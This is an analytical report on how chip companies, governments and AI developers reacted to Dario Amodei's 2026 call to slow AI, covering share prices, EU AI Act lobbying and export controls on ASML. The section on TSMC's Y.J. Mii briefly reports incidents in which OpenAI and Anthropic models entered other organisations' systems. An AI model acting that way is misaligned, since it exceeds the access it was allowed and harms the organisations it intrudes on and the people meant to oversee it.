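Other AI developers replied within hours. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman of OpenAI and Musk of xAI supported the call. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman committed OpenAI to the outside evaluators and promised more news soon. 신 (2026), in *AI 투자 속도조절론 부상하는데···K반도체 "주문 둔화 없다*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also shared the concern.

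The part of the plan that Altman firmly committed to matters least to chipmakers, because OpenAI could give a team of evaluators desks and laptops without cancelling any GPU orders. A limit on the rate of progress might reduce orders, but rival companies would have to trust each other, and the government would probably have to change how it applies competition law.

President Trump quickly opposed the idea. On Sunday 13 September he played down the risks and insisted that the United States must stay ahead in AI, according to 凤凰网. The next day he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in the United States. *앤스로픽이 던진 'AI 브레이크'…삼성·SK HBM 수요 흔드나* (권, 2026) reports that Trump told Huang that China might be involved in the push to slow AI, and that "we" would not let it happen. Huang agreed.

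The US competition regulator was also skeptical. American law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies that jointly hold back their products could break it even if their motive is safety. Amodei had asked for more freedom to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, answered that people should treat such requests with great suspicion, 권 reports.

The same objection would apply more strongly to chipmakers. If Samsung and SK Hynix agreed to make less memory, its price would rise and both might profit. Competition law exists to prevent such agreements. An executive who favoured a cap would therefore have good reason to let governments propose it and to be careful about supporting it in public.

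On 10 September, Huang argued that people were using alarm about AI to increase demand for cybersecurity products. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) presents this as one of the sharpest rebuttals to the developers' case for restraint, but Huang said it two days before Amodei's essay appeared. He answered directly on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual event of the software company Salesforce, where he said that safety is an engineering problem and that nobody has to choose between safety and speed.

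If Huang is right, there is no need to slow down. Engineers do make many dangerous machines safe while continuing to improve them. Amodei would presumably reply that engineers need time to find the faults, and that they have less of it when models help to build their successors. Huang also sells the chips that a slowdown might make less necessary, so he gives up nothing by saying this, though he may still be right.

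Some people are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. 권 mentions a theory that AI companies want a slower race so that they can spend less on GPUs and data centres. If they spent less, chipmakers would lose sales. But 권 found no sign that the safety debate had led big technology companies to cut their investment.

China's response did not make global coordination look any easier. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal a cold-war approach designed to hold back Chinese AI, 박 reports, while the foreign ministry said it preferred international cooperation to hostile competition. Two Associated Press stories from 16 September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), describe how hard the agreement would be to carry out and how the call had divided the industry.

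In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had since recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems to have objected to slower progress, and the same objection would apply to a limit on chip output.

Within three days of Amodei's essay, a slowdown had been publicly opposed by both Huang, whose company is a major customer of the suppliers, and the president, whose government decides American tariffs and export rules. A chip executive who privately shared Amodei's worries would have had strong reasons not to say so.

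### The share prices of 14 September

Stock markets were closed when Amodei published. The following Monday, Samsung's shares fell 4.1%, SK Hynix's 6.4% and TSMC's 1.2%, according to 박. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, gives smaller falls of 3.7% for Samsung and 5.3% for SK Hynix, which seem to be intraday figures. *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) puts SK Hynix's fall at 7%.

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. Suppose investors ignored the possibility of a slowdown before the weekend, then decided on Monday that it had some chance of happening. The price would then fall by roughly that chance multiplied by the part of its value that the company would lose in a slowdown. The table uses 박's figures to show how much value each company would have to lose in a slowdown to explain its fall.

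| Chance investors gave a slowdown | Loss for Samsung | Loss for SK Hynix | Loss for TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 64% | 12% |
| 20% | 20.5% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 2.4% |

The 6.4% fall could reflect either an unlikely slowdown that would ruin SK Hynix or a quite likely one that would do moderate damage, and nobody can tell which from the price alone.

Comparing the companies is more informative, because the chance of a slowdown was the same for all of them. In every row, SK Hynix loses about five times as much as TSMC. Investors may have judged SK Hynix more exposed because it depends heavily on HBM, while TSMC also makes processors for phones and much else. This comparison is still rough, because some companies' shares swing more than others' on any bad day, and each fall should first be compared with the company's usual movements.

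Besides Amodei's essay, that weekend's news included Altman's statement that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, partly because of worries about AI safety, according to 凤凰网. Investors could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI would have less money to spend on computing, regardless of the pace of research. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% during the day, far more than the chipmakers' shares, which suggests that concerns about OpenAI's finances contributed to the sell-off.

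Tokyo Electron, which like ASML sells equipment to chip factories, fell 3.7%. The comparison with ASML is rough because the two companies make different machines.

*삼전·닉스 덮친 'AI 속도조절론'···증권가 "그래도 간다* (이, 2026) reported on 16 September that Samsung and SK Hynix shares had rebounded, and that analysts blamed the fall on the market's mood rather than damage to the business. But Trump had promised in the meantime to prevent a slowdown, so investors may have decided that one was unlikely, not that it would be harmless.

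Analysts also said that slower progress in AI models need not mean fewer chips. Developers use accelerators to train new models, and then many more to run the finished models for customers (inference). If more and more people use existing models, chip sales can grow even while new models arrive less often. The investment firm Bernstein argued that a slowdown was not a pause, and that demand for AI chips now came more from inference, 财新网 reports. Bank of America called the dispute "noise" against the long-term trend in AI investment, according to 박.

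That is a good argument about Amodei's proposal, but it doesn't apply to an output cap, which would limit accelerators for inference as well as for training. It is also hard to tell from the share prices whether shares would fall more or less on news of a cap than on news of a voluntary slowdown. Investors on 14 September feared that customers would want fewer chips. Under a cap, customers would want as many as before but factories would make fewer, so prices might rise and make up for some of the lost sales.

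### Y.J. Mii's three-year-old superman

On 15 September, the day after the sell-off, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, said something about AI that sounded like a warning. He was speaking to students at National Taiwan University, where he had studied, at a forum called "Cross-Generational Dialogue: Questions and Answers for the AI Era", according to *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* (Chen, 2026).

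When a student asked how companies use AI internally, TSMC's COO, Mii, compared AI to a three-year-old superman who is very powerful but unaware of the damage he might do and unable to tell right from wrong. IT之家's *台积电COO米玉杰：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用* (2026) reports that Mii did not expand on the comparison and said little about the wider debate on AI's risks to humanity.

Mii's practical concern was protecting TSMC's secrets. He warned that employees who use AI carelessly could leak or lose data, and he mentioned the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems. TSMC is especially cautious about giving AI access to sensitive research. A rival that obtained the details of its next manufacturing process would save years of work, so a company could be this cautious without worrying about AI's effects on society.

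李's *研发作用有限？*, which relays a Bloomberg report, connects the remark with calls to slow AI down. The connection has some basis, since Mii cited the same kind of incident that alarmed Amodei and described a similar problem, a system with great ability and poor judgement. Few people would leave a three-year-old with such powers unsupervised, let alone make it stronger every few months.

But Mii concluded only that TSMC's staff should be careful. He didn't say whether developers should slow down or whether TSMC should make fewer of their chips. The remark helps show how a leading engineer sees today's models, but it is weak evidence about a slowdown. It is consistent with TSMC's written AI policy, which also covers only the company's own use of AI.

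Another of Mii's answers may matter more to Amodei's argument, because Amodei worries about AI speeding up its own development. Mii said TSMC does not yet expect AI to help much in developing the next generation of chip technology. The company is working on two future processes, A14 and A10, and the obstacles include a shortage of advanced equipment, which AI can't fix. If Mii is right, AI isn't yet doing much to speed up its own development through better chip manufacturing, although it could still do so through faster progress in software.

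### Who answered for the chip companies

Most of the chip industry's response came from unnamed sources. On 14 September, someone in the memory business told 박 that customers were still asking for more and that there was no sign of them cutting orders. Three days later, an industry source was more cautious, telling 권 that talk of a slowdown had not by itself changed demand for HBM, but that customers' production plans and the growth of data centres were worth watching. Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, also cites chip industry sources who expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising.

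These sources may well have been right about orders, but there had been only a few days for anything to change, and some customers had already signed long-term supply agreements. Anyone who worked for a memory company also had a reason to sound calm in the week its shares fell. Without names, readers can't tell whether the sources spoke for Samsung, SK Hynix or neither, or whether the same person spoke to more than one reporter.

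Their statement that customers hadn't slowed down also doesn't answer Amodei's question, which was whether developers should. 신 reports another view from the South Korean discussion, that the country's memory makers might find new opportunities if the United States manages chip supplies to stay ahead of China. That could be true under an export control, but is much less likely under a cap.

Neither 권 nor 박 quotes a named Samsung or SK Hynix executive on the call for a slowdown. Both reporters rely on what the companies said about their supply agreements in July, two months before Amodei's essay. TSMC's Wei and Mii took part in the same forum three days after the essay appeared, and a student could have asked Wei about it there. The closest thing to a public response from TSMC is Mii's superman remark, which he made in response to something else.

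ASML announced its third-quarter results on 14 October. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need, and a month after the call to slow down, ASML was under pressure to expand faster than it had planned.

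If anyone at the four companies answered Amodei directly during the autumn results calls, the answer attracted little attention. Analysts on those calls mostly ask about orders, prices and new factories.

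## What the companies ask of lawmakers on AI rules

Since July 2025, ASML has urged the European Union to delay, simplify or even scrap its AI Act. ASML's Christophe Fouquet has spoken a good deal about AI laws but has said little about whether AI models are dangerous.

The EU adopted that law, the AI Act, in 2024. It bans a few practices and puts duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act does not limit how many chips anyone may make or buy.

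### The request for a two-year delay

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for a "two-year clock-stop" on parts of the EU's AI Act. The chief executives of ASML and Mistral signed the letter, according to Kroet (2025), *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The signatories wanted to postpone the duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models. The duties on general-purpose models were due to start a month later.

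Heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reports that the signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They thought the regulations would stop companies in every industry from using AI on the scale they needed to compete. They also said a delay would reassure investors that Europe was serious about simplifying its rules.

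The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that the Commission refused, although Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* adds "at this stage". Within months the Commission proposed its own amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament approved in June 2026. The table compares what the companies asked for with what they got, using dates from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The last row assumes that the pause the companies requested would also have covered AI inside products.

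| Rules | Original start | With a two-year pause | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU gave the companies 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for high-risk uses, 12 months for products and none for general-purpose models. The rules on general-purpose models are the ones that most closely address the dangers that worry Dario Amodei. If the EU had granted the whole request, developers of the most capable models would have had no duty under the Act to assess severe risks until August 2027, almost a year after Amodei called for a slowdown.

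The companies had a fair point about legal uncertainty. The Act sets out what providers of high-risk systems must achieve, and technical standards are meant to explain how. A provider that follows an official standard is also legally presumed to have complied. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The EU gave the missing standards as a reason for the delay, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Their absence is a good reason to delay the rules until the standards exist, but not to abolish the rules.

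### The opinion piece of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, Fouquet and the chief executives of Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an opinion piece in newspapers in eight countries. It followed a meeting with von der Leyen, according to *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (Sterling, 2026). The timing was useful for industry because talks on the amendments had broken down about a week earlier over AI in products that already had their own safety laws.

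In the text, which ASML (2026) put on its website, the executives ask the EU to "reduce and simplify" its digital rules so that the rules work as "agile guardrails" instead of rigid, detailed requirements. They want companies to stay free to write their own contracts on sharing data and protecting intellectual property. They also want merger rules that let European companies grow larger, public support for flagship projects, and a permanent forum where business and political leaders can agree on policy.

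The executives' main reason is competitiveness. They write that Europe is still debating regulation more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, while others have moved on to using AI in robots and other physical systems.

The executives don't name the AI Act or any rule they would repeal, so it is hard to say what would change if the EU agreed. An "agile guardrail" could be a short law with strict penalties or a voluntary code. The executives also don't discuss harm from AI models.

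In the one sentence that bears on an output cap, the executives write that Europe must not "regulate ahead of innovation" and should shape standards by building and deploying. Anyone who applied this principle to chips would reject a cap, because the argument for a cap usually depends on acting early, before people lose control of a very capable system and might be unable to correct their mistake. But the executives were thinking mainly of industrial AI, where a company can often find a fault, fix it and carry on.

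### What industry got, and who objected

Two nights later, negotiators agreed on the amendments, which take machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the EU's existing machinery law, so that manufacturers have one set of rules to follow, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed this but wanted similar relief for makers of medical devices, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

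BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had argued the opposite. On the day the opinion piece appeared, BEUC and other civil society groups published the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which called for the Act to remain a single framework for all industries. After the deal, BEUC objected in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that sector rules had not been designed with AI in mind, which could leave gaps in protection. It also feared that people could get hurt when industrial machines failed. The deal apparently lets the Commission exempt more AI systems later without a new law, which Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, describes as a back door for deregulation.

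The two sides disagree about whether a general safety law can deal with the faults of AI. A control system that learned from data is harder to check than a blade guard, because it may behave differently after an update or in conditions that nobody tested. Industry can reply that the Commission now has the power to write rules for this problem, but that answer is reasonable only if the Commission uses the power.

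People also disagree about how much the amendments changed the Act. The European Parliament said in *AI Act* (2026) that they kept its main provisions. Amnesty International and other rights groups said in Amnesty's *EU* that the deal weakened the Act and emboldened industry lobbying. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real.

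Fouquet doesn't seem to have been satisfied with the deal either. On 20 May, two weeks after it, he told Reuters that the EU should scrap or revamp the Act, Sterling reports. He said the EU market attracts people but they are "usually scared about the amount of regulation", and he feared that red tape would leave Europe behind as industries adopted AI. In the same interview he asked for more consistent rules on selling chipmaking machines to China.

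"Scrap or revamp" is the reporter's paraphrase, and it could mean very different things. Scrapping the Act would end its bans and its duties on developers of the most capable models, while revamping it might mean only shorter forms and clearer definitions. To find out whether ASML would accept any law on dangerous AI, a government would have to ask Fouquet which he meant.

### ASML's second interest in AI law

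Mistral develops general-purpose models, so the chapter that it and ASML asked to postpone in the 2025 letter applies to it directly. ASML bought its stake in Mistral in September 2025, two months after they signed the letter, so the stake can't fully explain ASML's first request, although the companies may already have been in talks. By May 2026, Fouquet was campaigning with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, for lighter rules that would benefit Mistral, which ASML partly owned.

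The money involved is small for ASML. If the Act cost Mistral €10 million a year, ASML's share, based on its 11% stake, would be about €1.1 million. ASML's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times the €1.3 billion it had invested in Mistral.

ASML also has an interest as Mistral's customer. According to *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* (Vels, 2026), it wants to use Mistral's AI to interpret data from its machines and adjust thousands of their settings as they run. It also uses AI to design machines and find defects. If the Act delayed such tools or made them more expensive, it would affect ASML's own engineering work.

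ASML's interest in Mistral also gives it some reason not to want weaker rules. OpenAI and Google must follow the Act too when they offer models in the EU, so relaxing it would help Mistral's much larger rivals. Mistral would be hurt most by a rule that cost every developer the same amount, but it might benefit from one that applied only to the very largest models.

### Emergency powers over chip supplies

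A cap would regulate chip production, which the AI Act does not, so Fouquet's views on the EU's proposed revision of the Chips Act are better evidence of how he might react to a cap. The Commission presented the revision on 3 June 2026 as part of a package of technology laws. The revision would give the Commission emergency powers to direct chip supplies during shortages.

Fouquet welcomed the package's attention to increasing demand for European technology, according to Techzine's *ASML steunt EU-cloudplannen, maar waarschuwt voor bureaucratie*. But he opposed letting the Commission steer or monitor "strategic projects" eligible for state aid, because he thought such projects should respond to industry's needs. Euronext's *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try direct strategic projects* quotes his warning about "over-complication and bureaucracy".

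ASML's chief objected on practical grounds to emergency powers that would let the EU direct chip supplies. "If you don't have your own supply chain, then how do you intervene?" he asked in the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*. Only about 1% of ASML's sales are in Europe, compared with about 80% in Asia. Blackman (2026) likewise argues in *ASML's warning for Europe* that although Europe is strong in lithography, it depends on others for memory, packaging and cloud computing, so it can't steer chips to a European buyer by giving orders to ASML.

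This is a good argument against directing supplies, but a much weaker one against limiting them. Suppose an accelerator needs a lithography machine, a processor, memory and packaging, and Europe controls only the machine. Europe can't guarantee that anyone will receive an accelerator, because the other three suppliers might refuse. But it can slow the growth of everyone's output by withholding new machines, since limiting supply requires control of only one step. Blackman himself calls ASML a clear example of a global choke point.

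Fouquet also complained to the Financial Times that the Commission has too strong a temptation "to try to do the industry's job", citing its plans for data centres and chip factories. The same complaint would apply to a cap on accelerator production, since the industry currently decides how many to make. He does accept a role for the state, mainly in helping companies. In a June 2026 interview on Dailymotion, he said governments should use "regulation or lack of regulation in some cases" to make life easier for leading companies.

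Fouquet also promised shareholders in April that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). A cap on machines would conflict with that promise because it would require ASML to restrict supply deliberately.

### Requests in South Korea and the United States

Chey Tae-won of SK Group has asked for lighter regulation on behalf of South Korean business. In his New Year address as head of the chamber of commerce, published on 29 December 2025, he complained that companies face more rules and burdens as they grow. *Choi Tae-won*, an Asia Business Daily article that spells his name differently, reports that he wanted a "growth-friendly institutional environment" and more predictable rules, so that companies would not hesitate to invest in AI. He also proposed testing new rules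 in the country's regions.

SK Hynix would gain more than most from this, because it is one of the largest companies in South Korea. Defenders of rules that tighten with size would answer that a conglomerate has far more power over its suppliers and customers than a small firm does.

South Korea's AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect less than four weeks after the address. The newspaper's account doesn't name a particular law, so Chey may have meant the 52-hour limit on the working week, the rules on how conglomerates finance new factories, or the AI Basic Act. Longer hours for engineers or easier financing could help SK Hynix make more memory chips. Lighter duties on AI developers would help it only indirectly, if they led to more orders.

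In May 2026, Chey gave a more specific example, an "AI City" where people could try out AI on a large scale, according to Financial News. He also wanted AI agents to work in education, administration and healthcare. A test city could make adoption safer, because officials would see problems in one place before they spread. It would need exemptions from some existing rules, and how much it helped safety would depend on whether officials could stop a trial that went badly.

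In May 2025, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary told the US Commerce Department that tariffs on chips would make electronics more expensive, reduce demand and put its planned factories at risk. It asked the government to exempt companies that had already committed to building in the United States. AI laws affect TSMC less directly, because they mostly govern what its customers' customers do with finished chips. A cap on chip supply would raise the same concern about investment as tariffs.

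If Samsung asked for lighter AI rules, it might only be protecting a phone feature, and the request would reveal little about its memory business.

### From AI rules to a limit on chips

Companies that resist rules on AI products might resist a cap even more, because it could hurt their business more. The AI Act creates some paperwork for ASML and perhaps slightly lowers Mistral's value, while a cap could reduce ASML's machine orders. Fouquet's dislike of official steering and Chey's desire for growth also support this conclusion.

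But some of their complaints about AI law would not apply to a cap. The signatories of the 2025 letter objected to complex, overlapping rules. A cap could be fairly simple, with one number for each of a few manufacturers, although officials would still have to define an accelerator and check the factories. An executive could consistently think detailed rules on AI products are a nuisance and a limit on chips is a cleaner way to reduce the danger. There is no evidence that Fouquet or Chey thinks so, but their requests on AI law don't rule it out.

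The complaint about competitiveness could be an argument for or against an international cap on new accelerators. European companies fear that the AI Act will slow them down while American and Chinese rivals continue freely. An international cap would bind the rivals' suppliers too, and ASML has no competitor in EUV machines that could take its orders. But the seven executives also want Europe to "catch up with global competitors", and a cap could make that harder by limiting the supply of new accelerators while Europe is behind. They might be more willing to accept a cap that reserved a larger share of accelerators for European buyers, although Fouquet would then face the same kind of official allocation that he opposed in June.

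## ASML's record under Dutch and American export controls

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has never let it. It has sold many DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers, but since 2023 the Netherlands and the United States have restricted exports of some of those too. ASML's leaders have complained more and more openly about the restrictions, but as far as is publicly known, the company has obeyed them.

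### From a blocked sale to a ban on newer DUV machines

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy pressure from the United States, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned instead to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

By October 2021 the US government also wanted to stop ASML from selling China immersion DUV machines, which print finer detail by putting a liquid between the lens and the wafer. A Dutch member of the European Parliament told Fortune (2021) that the Biden administration had "gone too far". He pointed out that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on controlling exports of civilian goods with military uses, did not list the machines, and that China could already buy them from Nikon of Japan. If ASML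 alone had stopped selling them, Nikon could have taken its orders.

Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until 2024, was fairly restrained about the export controls. Fortune (2023) reports that in January 2023, with a DUV ban looking likely, he told investors that the industry was "bifurcating into blocs" as governments backed local chipmaking and tightened export controls. ASML had a waiting list of about two years at the time. A Citi analyst thought that a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would have little effect on the company's long-term growth.

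In September 2023 the Dutch government began requiring a licence for exports of the NXT:2000 series and anything newer, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. ASML warned its Chinese customers that they should not expect to receive those machines from the start of 2024 onwards.

That October, the United States went further on its own and restricted two older, mid-range ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with two sets of licensing rules.

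Shortly before the end of 2023, the Dutch government also withdrew part of a licence for shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i that year. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that this affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its 2023 results. It also said that it had asked US officials to clarify what the American rules covered.

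### How the licences work

ASML must get a licence from the Dutch government before it exports certain types of machine. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or, as with the 2050i and 2100i, partly revoke it, so the effect of the controls depends on their decisions. No Chinese buyer has ever received an EUV machine, so the licence requirement has worked as a ban on EUV sales to China. For DUV machines, the effect depends on the customer. According to *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU* (van Gerven, 2024), ASML could not sell its most advanced DUV machines to "certain Chinese fabs" in October 2024. This wording implies that other Chinese factories could still buy them.

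American export law can also apply to a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands. Normally it applies only if American parts and technology make up more than a set share of the machine's value, usually 25% for goods going to China. Section 734.4(a)(3) of the US Export Administration Regulations removes that minimum for certain lithography machines bound for factories that make advanced chips, so a single American part is enough. But the section makes an exception if the exporting country has its own export controls on the machine.

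Suppose a DUV machine costs €50 million and contains American parts worth €2 million, or 4% of the total. Under the ordinary rule, ASML would not need American permission to sell it to China, but under the October 2023 rule it would if the machine was going to an advanced factory. Once the Dutch government puts the machine on its own control list, ASML needs Dutch permission instead.

In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) welcomed the rule as a way to harmonise licensing. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the company called it a "technical change" that would not affect its finances and said it had already been complying with the American rules.

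ASML had to deal with one office instead of two. The Dutch government regained the right to decide, but it did so by adopting a control that the United States had already imposed.

### Fouquet's complaints

Christophe Fouquet replaced Wennink in 2024. By then, the dispute over export controls had moved on to older machines and repairs. That April, the United States was pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing equipment it had already sold to China, according to Fortune (2024). Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so ending servicing could reduce Chinese chip output even if ASML sold the same number of new machines.

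In July, Fouquet told a reporter that it was "not acceptable" to make manufacturing harder for China without creating alternatives elsewhere. Fortune (2024) notes that China had 18 projects for mature chips, which are older and simpler, due to start operating that year, more than any other country. Fouquet was worried because somebody has to make these chips. He might find an output cap even less acceptable, because it would deliberately leave a shortage, but a cap on accelerators would not affect most of the factories he was talking about.

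Two days before the Dutch rule of September 2024, Fouquet told an investor conference that American restrictions had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case for them was "getting harder and harder" to make. He hoped that resistance from America's allies would bring an "equilibrium" and some stability for the industry (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*). Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, had recently said he would weigh ASML's interests against the American demands on servicing.

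Fouquet then appealed more directly to European governments. "What is right for the Netherlands? What is right for Europe?" he asked that October in a London interview carried by the South China Morning Post. In March 2025 he told The Economist that Europe should "decide for itself what it wants" (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*).

Van Gerven considers Fouquet more outspoken than Wennink, though both men warned that interfering with the global supply chain could disrupt supply and raise costs. Some of the difference may come from their circumstances, since the Dutch rules in Wennink's time mostly covered ASML's newer machines, while Fouquet faced demands that threatened much more of the company's Chinese business. ASML complied with the export controls under both CEOs.

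Fouquet also accepts part of the case for controls. In December 2024 he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the EUV ban "really has an effect" and would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West (zhangxinyue, 2024). In a more recent interview, he said that controls should protect the most advanced technology without completely shutting a country out of the global supply chain, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). He agrees with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a company can keep its lead by selling China older generations, according to an interview republished by AIChief.

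This position suits ASML well. ASML gives up EUV sales to China, but other customers are waiting to buy those machines, and it can keep selling DUV machines to China. His support for the EUV ban would be stronger evidence of restraint if the ban had left ASML with machines it couldn't sell.

### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers criticized the DUV sales. In October 2025 a US House committee said that ASML and other equipment makers were boosting China's chip industry and supporting its military, according to The Edge Singapore.

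On 2 April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. A draft, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), allows 60 days after enactment to identify the chokepoints.

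A US bill would give America's allies 150 days to match its restrictions on selling and servicing advanced equipment in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It would do so through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods that use American software, technology or components, according to Manufacturing Dive. The bill as introduced would also have ended all servicing of the restricted machines in China, including software updates and spare parts.

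While Congress considered the bill, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be running in China. The company denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). 凤凰网 reports that ASML gave the US government a list of its EUV machines, which showed 314 in operation worldwide, 26 retired and none in mainland China. Fouquet later said that the company knows where each one is and how it is running. The list is ASML's own evidence, but it is plausible because a hidden machine would be difficult to keep working without the company's help.

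ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, criticised the MATCH Act in October, saying it would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

The Dutch government also objected to the bill, mainly because it would let the United States decide what a Dutch company may export. In November the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. He said that if it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely imprudent and said he would raise it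 with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami that month, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

Congress has gone ahead anyway with a group of chip bills, which Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

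The version that Scott approved would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the servicing outright. This is the closest the record comes to showing ASML soften a restriction, although it isn't clear whether the company's objections, the Dutch government's or something else persuaded the negotiators. How much the change helps ASML will depend on how often the United States gives permission.

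### Security, business and China's own machines

Supporters of the MATCH Act can point out that Chinese chipmakers have made advanced chips on DUV machines not designed for the task, by exposing each wafer several times. The method costs more and produces fewer working chips, but Huawei uses it to make its Ascend AI processors, according to IO+. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running. FDD Action, a Washington group that has endorsed the bill, calls DUV the "most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain.

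This is a good reply to Fouquet's claim that the security case is weakening. If some of the machines make AI processors for Huawei, the United States has a security reason to care about them, even if Fouquet is right that most make ordinary chips.

The bill's sponsors also think the present rules are too easy to evade. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts argues that China uses front companies to get around restrictions on named companies. A countrywide rule would avoid this problem because officials would no longer have to work out who was behind each buyer.

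In the same statement, though, Ricketts complains that American restrictions are stronger than those of the allies, which "puts American companies last". He wants to protect American equipment makers as well as national security, so Fouquet is at least partly right about economic motives. Critics of Washington also told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, IO+'s source, that the American government kept granting exemptions to American firms. For example, the government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

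A DUV ban might help China build its own machines, but this is harder to settle. Fouquet says ASML has held close to 100% of China's lithography market for almost 30 years, and that it can preserve the technology gap with China by selling equipment more than a decade behind the frontier. If Chinese factories could no longer buy from ASML, they would have to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which would gain money and experience. Other critics of a ban fear that factories without access to servicing would take ASML's scanners apart and copy them.

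John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Het Financieele Dagblad that he expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, whatever the West decides.

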